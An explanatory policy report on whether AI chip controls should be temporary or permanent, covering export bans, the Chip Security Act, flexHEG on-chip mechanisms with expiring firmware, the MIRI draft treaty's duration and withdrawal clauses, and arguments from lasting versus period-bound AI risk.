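# Should AI chip governance be temporary or permanent?

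## AI chip controls and the ways they can end

AI chip governance is the attempt to control who obtains AI chips and what they do with them. These chips are specialised processors, usually in data centres, that do the vast amount of simple arithmetic needed to train or run a large AI model. Frontier developers buy them in bulk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one such developer using more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, and most proposed chip rules set their limits in FLOP.

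The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Researchers have proposed treaties and mechanisms built into chips that would go much further. Supporters of such controls disagree about how long they should last. Some want a permanent power, with whoever holds it accountable for how they use it. Others think that states, firms and chip owners will accept controls only if they see a credible way for the controls to end.

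### Why chips are a point of control

Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it anywhere in the world, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a government can refuse an export licence; and quantifiable, because operations can be counted.

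Very few companies make AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, according to the Japanese magazine FACTA's *次の10年もASML「1強」／折れたTSMCとサムスン* (2026). Nvidia holds about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The big cloud companies are reducing that share with their own designs, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes those chips too. Ownership is nearly as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, while all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. A rule that binds a few firms in a few countries therefore covers most of the supply. It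 also leaves most of the chip industry alone. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Ansari warns that this concentration will not last and that governments are running out of time to use it.

Export controls act at the border, but smugglers get chips past it. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Smuggling has led to interest in on-chip mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) that report on or limit how the owner uses the chip.

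Some of these mechanisms are much closer to ready than others. The simplest is a location check, in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted server and the delay shows the maximum distance between them. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, finds such checks feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and useful to enforcers, though with significant shortcomings. The US semiconductor trade association has called the tracking in one bill, the Chip Security Act, potentially infeasible. Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip is much further off, and Ansari says it still needs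 research and development.

### Authority, rule and mechanism

A control on AI chips can have three layers. The legal authority is the statute, treaty or order that gives somebody the power to make rules. The rule in force is what chip owners must do today, such as obtain a licence before any training run above 10^26 operations. The mechanism is the feature of the hardware that reports on compliance or enforces it.

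Each layer can exist without the others. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government relied on the developers' own figures and had no mechanism in the chips to check them. A mechanism can also be installed but not used. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that the government require security features on the most powerful chips, and added that these "need not be used immediately".

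Where a mechanism does enforce a rule, whoever can sign the instructions that the chip accepts holds the practical power. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model of how to govern AI agents, treats the signing key for chip licences as the source of governance authority. If a legislature ends a rule but leaves the keys with the same holders, they keep their practical power over the chips.

### How flexHEG works

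The most detailed design for a mechanism with changeable rules is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general idea, and two companion reports cover the engineering and the international uses. Nobody has yet deployed a full version.

The main component of the design is the guarantee processor, a small auxiliary computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the instructions and data that pass in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements with a private key. An owner can use it to prove how much compute went into training a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of the operations behind the results it handles, with a separate entry for every chip that contributed, and sends the log along whenever data moves to another chip. The separate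 entries prevent double counting. If one chip performs 2,000 operations, passes the result to a second chip that performs 1,000, and then gets the result back, a single running total would count the first 2,000 twice and reach 5,000, while the log gives the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that the log for a million chips would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the normal traffic between them. The owner can then show that training the model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing anything else about it.

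A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If somebody tries to break in, a detection system wipes the secret keys, and the device can no longer sign valid statements. The designers can also have the system blow many microscopic fuses, which permanently ruins the chip. The detection system works separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

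Besides producing evidence, the device can use its firmware to enforce a ruleset, in which case the guarantee processor blocks any operation that would break a rule.

The people in charge of the rules change them by writing new firmware and signing it with their private keys. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against its list of n authorised signers and accepts the update if at least k of them have signed. Who belongs on the list is a political choice. Petrie and colleagues allow for anyone from the chip owner alone to a quorum of states. For a treaty, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a small set of major states or blocs should all have to sign every new rule, which would give each of them a veto.

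An owner could decline to install a stricter rule, so each update expires after a set period, perhaps three months, measured by the device's own clock. If the owner has not installed a newer update by then, the chip stops working. Petrie and colleagues consider this kind of expiry the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely, because an owner can block a signal to stop but still needs a renewal to keep the chip running. However, if the approvers fail to agree on the next update, every chip locks. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, keep the current rules in force for longer.

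### Why changeable rules raise the question of duration

A fixed limit built into a chip at the factory lasts as long as the chip does, and the buyer knows the terms at purchase. The buyer of a flexHEG chip can't know its future terms, because the same hardware can carry a strict limit this year, a looser one next year and none the year after, or the reverse. Petrie and colleagues consider this the design's great advantage, since rules can be updated as the technology changes and removed when they are no longer useful. They also foresee temporary uses, such as states guaranteeing to each other that they won't train models beyond existing capabilities while the risk of losing control of such models appears high.

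Limits on future rules might be written into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version drops forced updates, so that owners install a new ruleset only if it gives them more freedom. But then nobody can add a restriction when a new danger is discovered, or make owners repair a security flaw. Another option is a baseline ruleset, a minimum of permitted computing, such as work on small clusters, that no later update can take away. Nobody could reliably patch flaws in the baseline either. Petrie and colleagues judge that limits on the content of future updates are most likely infeasible in early versions, and they doubt that the people who set the rules would accept such limits even if they were feasible. An update can even change who approves the next one, so an owner who wants to know how long the control will last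 has to look to the law and to the holders of the keys.

### Five forms of duration

The table applies five forms to one imaginary control, a licence requirement for very large training runs.

| Form | What ends the control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | A date in the text, unless somebody renews it | The requirement ends on 31 December 2030 unless parliament votes to extend it |
| Conditional ending | A stated event, whatever the date | The requirement ends when an agreed panel certifies a reliable safety test for models of that size |
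| Review clause | Nothing automatic | The regulator must reassess the requirement every three years, and it stays in force meanwhile |
| Unlimited duration with a right to withdraw | Nothing for the treaty as a whole, though any party may leave | A treaty imposes the requirement without an end date, and a state can leave on six months' notice |
| Emergency declaration renewed each year | The passing of a year, unless the executive signs again | A president imposes the requirement under an emergency and extends the emergency every January |

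In practice, these forms differ in what happens if nobody acts. A sunset ends the control unless its supporters win a vote, while a review clause keeps the control in place unless its opponents act to end it. An emergency that must be renewed every year works like a very short sunset, except that one signature may be enough to renew it. A conditional ending depends on who judges whether the condition is met, and if nobody can ever show that it is, the control is effectively permanent.

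The wording of a control can also differ from what people expect to happen. A nominal sunset is one that its drafters expect to be renewed routinely. A permanent authority is a power with no end date in its text, but it may not last long. For example, a new president revoked Executive Order 14110 about fifteen months after it was issued. An off-ramp is any way that those under a control can expect to be released from it, whether through a date, a condition or withdrawal.

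Some of these forms have counterparts in hardware. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner locks a chip to a ruleset for a fixed term and cannot undo the choice until the term ends. Like a law with a sunset clause, the commitment stops restricting people when it expires. The three-month life of a firmware update has the opposite effect, because when an enforced ruleset lapses, the chip stops or falls back to a restrictive minimum. A series of short firmware terms can therefore keep a control in place indefinitely.

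Suppose a cloud company buys a flexHEG chip in January 2030. The statute authorizing the control has no end date, but the rule made under it, a cap on training compute, lapses after two years. The guarantee processor and its enclosure last as long as the chip. In January 2032 the cap lapses in law, but the firmware may keep enforcing it until the signers issue a version without it. If they stop signing altogether, the chip stops working. Even after they remove the cap, the chip remains controllable for as long as it runs, because the ministry can write a new cap the next day and send it to the same device.

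### The two views

Those who favour a permanent authority argue that the danger may have no end date. Petrie and colleagues base their whole proposal on the assumption that AI could prove as dangerous as nuclear technology, and if that is right, the danger will not end on a date set in advance. Rivals could wait for a fixed end date, and the control might lapse just when it mattered most. If everyone involved expects renewal, the date also misleads the people whose consent it helped to win. It draws attention to when the power ends and away from who holds it and how they use it. On this view, it would be better to say openly that the control has no planned end and to concentrate on making the authority accountable, with a holder who must report, can be overruled and can be removed. The power could still be repealed if the case for it failed.

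The case for temporary controls is that they would be easier to agree on. Chip makers must build the mechanism, owners must buy it and states must sign, and each would be accepting a restriction that others control. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules could cheaply exert great power over how the chips are used. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would find it unacceptable to be shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely. Nobody knows which rules will look sensible in ten years. An end date makes those who want to keep the controls justify them again with new evidence, and it lets a doubtful government agree without permanently binding its successors. If the main powers would join temporary controls but refuse permanent ones, the temporary controls would do more for safety.

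These arguments mix three questions: how long a control is needed, what will win consent for it, and what can honestly be said about how long it will last. The first depends on how dangerous the models are, what defences exist, and how long a limit on chips can still hold anyone back. The second depends on how voters, companies and governments behave. An end date may well make no difference to them, or a different concession might do more. O'Gara and colleagues, for instance, suggest that firms might adopt on-chip mechanisms because better monitoring could spare them wider export controls. The third depends on what the people who write a date into a control expect to happen. Answering one question doesn't answer the others. A negotiator might believe that the danger will last for generations and that states will sign for only ten years at a time. Whether a ten-year treaty would then be honest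 depends on whether the parties have really left open what happens in the eleventh year.

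## What current laws and proposals say about duration

Few AI chip controls have an end date. The clearest exception is a bill before the US Congress that would keep the most advanced chips out of China for 18 months. Most of the others would last until someone ended them, and they differ in who could do that and how hard it would be.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed clauses on duration in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and want governments to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

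Three US bills are much closer to taking effect. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips end up, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of the best chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make chips. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed before attaching the bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

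| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | End date or condition | Review | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | Researchers' proposal | No date; its authors want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Conference of all parties every three years | The Executive Council by consensus, which at first means the United States and China |
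| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Bill, due to go into the defence bill | None | Yearly reports on better mechanisms, the last about five years after enactment | Congress; the Commerce Secretary can also waive requirements |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bill, due to go into the defence bill | 18 months for the ban on the most advanced chips | Congress gets 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | The ban lapses unless Congress extends it |
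| US rule on remote access to chips | In force since 19 November 2026 | Its status as an interim final rule sets none | Agencies usually invite comments after issuing such a rule | The Commerce Department or Congress |
| China's draft export controls | Draft of October 2026 | A duty to register exports in advance lasts until the final list takes effect | The final list will replace the draft | The Chinese government |
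| FlexHEG | Design; nobody has deployed a full version | Each firmware update expires, perhaps after three months, but the device stays controllable for life | Each new update | A quorum of the authorised signers |

### The MIRI draft agreement

The agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. The limit is strict enough to rule out a run the size of the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, but people could keep using existing models. An Executive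 Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would handle definitions, inspections and tests.

Article XV of the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues gives it "unlimited duration", a phrase they took from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They point out that treaties without an expiry date are common. They also explain that the halt might need to last for decades, and that leaders could shorten it later if they came to think a shorter halt was acceptable.

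The paper describes circumstances in which the restrictions might end. These may include a strong field of alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. World leaders may also want to see progress on unemployment, concentration of power or geopolitical instability. These conditions appear only in the paper's explanatory text, and Article XV refers to none of them. The agreement would therefore be legally permanent, and the conditions would only state an intention to end it.

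### Could anybody test the lifting conditions?

Some of the conditions are much easier to check than others. Inspectors could test the controls on misuse by trying to get a model to help with a weapon, and the controls on proliferation by comparing the chips in data centres with sales records. They could also check whether a globally monitored project exists, but this couldn't help the parties decide when to resume, because they would have to set up the project themselves and would presumably do so only after making that decision. Whether the project was cautious enough would remain a matter of judgement.

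A survey could measure consensus among researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. They don't specify who should be surveyed before the restrictions end, or how much agreement would be enough. Researchers can also agree and still be wrong, because they would be judging a system that nobody has built.

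The record of solved alignment problems is the hardest condition to interpret. Researchers would have to build it using models from before the agreement and new ones below the compute cap. Yet Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to emerge only once AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, ten years of success with weaker models would be poor evidence about the first superintelligent one. Better theory might partly solve this by explaining why a method should keep working as models become more capable, but then the parties would be relying on the theory, and the length of the record would matter much less.

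The draft does not assign anyone to decide whether the conditions have been met. Article XIV lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could each initially veto any amendment to lift the ban. Other members could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. A state that joined expecting the restrictions to end once alignment was solved would have no way to make the council decide whether that had happened.

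Article XII of the same draft does include end conditions that can be checked. It authorises "protective actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. A state that takes such an action must publish the conditions on which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, or when inspectors verify that the other side has surrendered or destroyed its chips. It may also decide for itself that the threat has passed. These conditions are easier to write because an inspector can confirm that a data centre has been dismantled, whereas no comparable inspection could yet show that a superintelligence would be safe to build. More careful drafting could therefore fix only part of the problem. The parties could name a panel, a voting rule and a list of tests today, but they couldn't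 yet know that passing the tests meant safety.

### Review and withdrawal

The agreement also has a review clause, which requires the Executive Council to call a conference of all the parties every three years. The conference would assess the agreement's operation to make sure that its purposes "are being realized", a phrase from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its formal task is therefore to judge whether the ban is working. Delegates could still ask whether the ban is necessary, but the conference could not end it, and the restrictions would continue if the delegates failed to agree. Scher and colleagues chose three years, rather than the nuclear treaty's five, because AI changes quickly, and they think the interval may need to be even shorter.

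The limits could also change between conferences. Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models trained within the rules, and the results inform decisions about whether the thresholds are still right. The body can then change technical definitions unless the council vetoes it. According to the commentary, relaxing a threshold requires consensus on the council. In principle, the council could let the cap rise gradually until it restricted hardly anyone, while the agreement remained in force.

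Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a member may leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms treaties often contain this wording, and the Outer Space Treaty has the same notice period, although the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. During those 12 months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a custodian the council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties.

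Article XII would also still apply to a state that withdrew. The remaining members could sabotage or bomb its facilities if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. The state would lose its say in the agreement and its right to AI infrastructure, but in practice it would still be bound by the ban. Withdrawal is normally one of the ways out of a treaty of unlimited duration, but this agreement wouldn't release a state that left, because one state leaving to race for superintelligence could prompt others to do the same. A right to withdraw on these terms would do little to reassure a government worried about making a permanent commitment.

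The paper also describes even tougher options that it left out. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters. Or every new chip could need a licence that several states must keep approving, similar to flexHEG's expiring firmware updates. If one of those states left, the others could withhold approval and its chips would stop working.

In a scenario sketched by Scher and colleagues, some form of international authority would remain even after the halt ended successfully. The scenario, in an appendix, has six stages, and they call it hypothetical and do not recommend it as a plan. The full restrictions begin in the fourth stage, and the world works on the unsolved problems in the fifth. In the sixth, it builds superintelligence safely and "maintains safety and coordination mechanisms".

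### Emergency rules that lapse after thirty days

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses short time limits within a larger system of control. The head of a new international agency could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would last thirty days unless a 15-member council approved keeping it longer. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a simple majority of those voting would decide.

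The new threshold has a sunset, because the old one returns if the council does nothing. The arrangement would let the agency respond quickly to a discovery that made smaller training runs dangerous, without letting one official set the limit indefinitely.

Another thirty-day limit in the same draft offers less protection. A developer would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before starting it, and the run would count as approved if the agency did not reply within thirty days. But the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked by sending a notice. A member state could appeal against an excessive delay to the agency's director or to the council.

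### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the House defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By July, Senate leaders were planning to add the act to their own defence bill, according to a news report reproduced by Senator Jim Banks's office (*Tech*, 2026). The final wording may differ from the June version.

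The June text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China. It need not be part of the chip. Besides location checks through firmware, the department could accept regular audits at the buyer's site or statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for.

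The requirement has no expiry date, but some of the reporting on it does. The department would have to study possible improvements and report to Congress within two years of enactment, "and annually thereafter for three years". If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the first report would be due by the end of 2028 and the last by the end of 2031. The reports would have to cover how much stronger mechanisms would cost, how well they would detect smuggling, and how much it would cost to defeat them.

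One yearly study of the chip market would continue indefinitely, and it would require the Commerce Secretary to assess how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. That assessment bears on the Secretary's power to waive any requirement in the act, which is the closest thing in the text to a conditional ending. To use the waiver, the Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export control powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary would also have to send Congress a quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. Because the waiver depends on competition from foreign chips, an end to smuggling would not be enough to trigger it.

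The act would not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would shut a chip down remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a permitted area. The act also would not direct the Secretary to require location checks that involve physical changes to the hardware, or to apply its rules to chips inside the United States.

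Read literally, these clauses limit only what the Secretary must do and do not forbid the Secretary from doing more. Another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind US chip controls. A court might read the kill-switch clause more broadly, but a flat prohibition would have been a stronger promise.

The clauses still matter for duration, because they affect what would remain if the control ended. Congress could end a system of audits by repealing the law, which would leave the chips unchanged, but a flexHEG device could still block operations after a repeal. The June text doesn't require anyone to build such hardware.

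The 2025 bill, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces, was stricter in several ways.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year |
| What exporters need | Location verification | Any of several mechanisms, including audits and attestations |
| Ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Commerce must study them | No specific duty to study them |
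| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Waiver for competitiveness | None | Yes, with notice to Congress |
| Clause on kill switches | None | Yes |
| Yearly reports | End after about five years | End after about five years |
| Expiry date for the requirement | None | None |

The wording softened again between March and June 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version, which required the mechanisms to verify diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text requires this only as far as it is consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations. A reluctant department could therefore weaken the requirement from the start by recommending very little.

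Both the 2025 and the June 2026 versions also require the yearly reports to include any recommendations for relaxing other export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. A buyer in a restricted country might accept tracking in the hope of easier access to chips, although the department would not have to loosen anything.

### An export ban for eighteen months

The AI OVERWATCH Act endorses President Trump's ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to "countries of concern" and would keep it in place for 18 months, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the bill's sponsor. Faisal describes the period as "at least 18 months" and names Nvidia's Blackwell chips as the main target. Blackwell chips are one generation ahead of the H200, which the US government still allows into China case by case. Banks' office says the act would also write the January 2026 rule on H200 exports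 into law and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

If the 18-month ban were signed into law and took effect at the end of December 2026, it would run until the end of June 2028. After that, the Commerce Department would still have its general power to require export licences, so the administration of the day could approve sales of Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers, refuse them or issue its own ban. The end date would most directly affect the president, who would regain the power to approve such sales, but Nvidia and its Chinese customers would still need that approval.

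The act combines a temporary prohibition with a lasting authority. Unlike the Chip Security Act, it would give Congress a reason to review what the prohibition had achieved, because keeping the prohibition in statute after mid-2028 would require a new vote.

### What "interim final rule" means

The US rule on remote access to chips is already in force. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). BIS is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

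In American rulemaking, "interim" describes a stage in the procedure and does not set an end date for the rule. An agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and then issues a final rule. The June text of the Chip Security Act follows this order, with a proposal due after 270 days and a final rule after a year. An agency that issues an interim final rule skips the proposal. The rule takes legal effect first, and the agency usually invites comments afterwards. It may then revise the rule, confirm it or leave it as it is.

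The label "interim" is a poor guide to how long a chip rule will last. The Commerce Department issued the October 2022 controls on chip exports to China as an interim final rule, and they have lasted, with amendments, for four years. In January 2025 it used the same procedure for a worldwide licensing system known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, a new administration announced that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it.

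The Commerce Department can change or withdraw the remote-access rule without a vote in Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act also covers remote access, according to Faisal. Once such a restriction is in a statute, the department cannot remove it alone.

### Start dates, promises and drafts

Other recent measures specify when they begin more clearly than when they end. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The AI OVERWATCH Act also sets an 18-month period, but as the length of its export ban rather than a delay before controls apply.

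The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety and does not control chips. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company could break that promise the following year without anyone having to repeal a law.

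China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, some involving computing clusters. Exporters must register exports of these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Anybody could check whether this temporary duty has ended. But the final list also brings in the lasting controls, so exporters have little reason to welcome it.

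### What the drafting reveals

Clauses like these are good evidence of what their drafters were willing to write. Scher and colleagues, who didn't have to win over a foreign ministry or a chip company, wrote an agreement that a state could leave only by giving up its AI infrastructure. Huizenga's bill, which had to get through Congress, gained longer deadlines, a waiver and the clause on kill switches between May 2025 and June 2026, but no expiry date. Critics may not have asked for one, or supporters may have refused, and we can't tell which from the two texts alone.

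The wording of these laws and proposals is weak evidence of how long any control will last. Congress could renew the 18-month export ban in 2028 and again after that. The tracking requirement has no end date, but a Commerce Secretary could waive it soon after it begins. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could lift the halt after five years or keep it for fifty without changing the clause on duration.

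## How long the danger lasts and how long chip controls can reach it

The MIRI draft has no end date because its drafters think advanced AI could remain dangerous for decades. But the draft relies mainly on limiting chips, and any such limit may stop being effective while AI is still dangerous. Whether chip controls should be permanent therefore depends on how long AI stays dangerous and how long dangerous AI requires large numbers of chips.

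### The argument from a lasting danger

The argument for an authority with no planned end runs as follows:

1. Once people can build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, somebody will always be able to build or run one.
2. Defences may never become good enough to make such systems harmless.
3. As long as a danger has no reliable defence, somebody must have the power to stop people from building or using the systems that cause it.
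4. Some authority must therefore last indefinitely.

There is good evidence that dangerous capabilities would be hard to take back. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are ordinary files, and those of the largest open models take up about a terabyte. Training also leaves copies on many chips. Peter Barnett of MIRI points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that nobody knows how a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards they would have to police even small clusters.

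It is less certain that defence will always lag behind. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, and they name biological weapons as a possible example. Their other example, cyberattacks, fits less well, because they suggest that people may eventually secure all critical computer systems, though only after a period in which AI can attack them faster than anyone can repair them. If so, the danger would end, and a temporary control could cover it.

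The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and nobody can put a ball back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons would have been one if people could have made them at home from common materials. According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things or solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and some people are always willing to cause destruction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death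 of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, a control with a fixed end date is the wrong remedy, because nobody knows when a black ball will come. The world would need to be always able to watch for one and respond. To show what this might involve, Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", a collar fitted with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear.

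Even if all the premises are right, they show only that some authority is needed. It could screen orders for synthetic DNA, inspect laboratories or police the use of models. The case for a permanent authority over chips also requires the premise that limiting chips will keep limiting the danger.

### A dangerous period

Others expect the danger to be concentrated in a particular period. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity entered such a period with the first nuclear test in 1945. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years, with most of the risk coming from AI. He thinks the period can last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either destroy itself or bring the risk down and keep it down, a state he calls "existential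 security".

This does not necessarily favour temporary controls, because Ord's safe state relies on lasting safeguards. The danger might end only because a permanent institution was containing it, in which case abolishing the institution would bring the danger back.

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, doubts that the risk will fall so far. *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) finds none of the usual reasons for expecting it to, such as economic growth, greater wisdom and the settlement of other planets, strong enough. Thorstad also uses a simple model to show that the value of removing risk now depends on whether later risk falls. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, with probability r, and that all centuries are equally valuable. Humanity can then expect (1 − r)/r more centuries. At Ord's one in six, that is five. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the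 later risk would raise the expected number to six. The gain is one century for any value of r.

The result is very different if the risk drops after this century. If the risk is one in six this century and one in a thousand in every later century, humanity can expect about 833 centuries. Removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000, so the same protection adds about 167 centuries.

Thorstad models the value of preventing extinction in general, but the model also applies to chip controls. A control has little benefit beyond the period it covers if the danger is unchanged when it ends, but it could be far more valuable if it lasts until the danger has passed a peak. Supporters of temporary controls therefore need to explain what will have improved by the time the controls end.

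### Time to adapt

One answer is that society will have adapted. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two policy targets. A frontier target is the most advanced system at any given time, which always needs a huge number of chips. A fixed-capability target is a specific ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, which quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce after the first model acquires it. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

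Toner would treat the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly see the ability coming and ends when bad actors can get it. Governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment, build the capacity to make vaccines quickly, screen DNA orders and help power companies improve their security. Developers could lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for a year or two, and better forecasting would let this work start earlier.

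*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers can build them, and that it also blocks beneficial uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes the related point that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. The essay concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, and a buffer achieves nothing if nobody uses it to build defences.

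Without further controls, the buffer may be short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Few governments could rebuild their hospitals' computer systems in that time. Toner accepts that the approach could fail if AI advances very fast, if several threats arrive together or if the defences are too hard to build.

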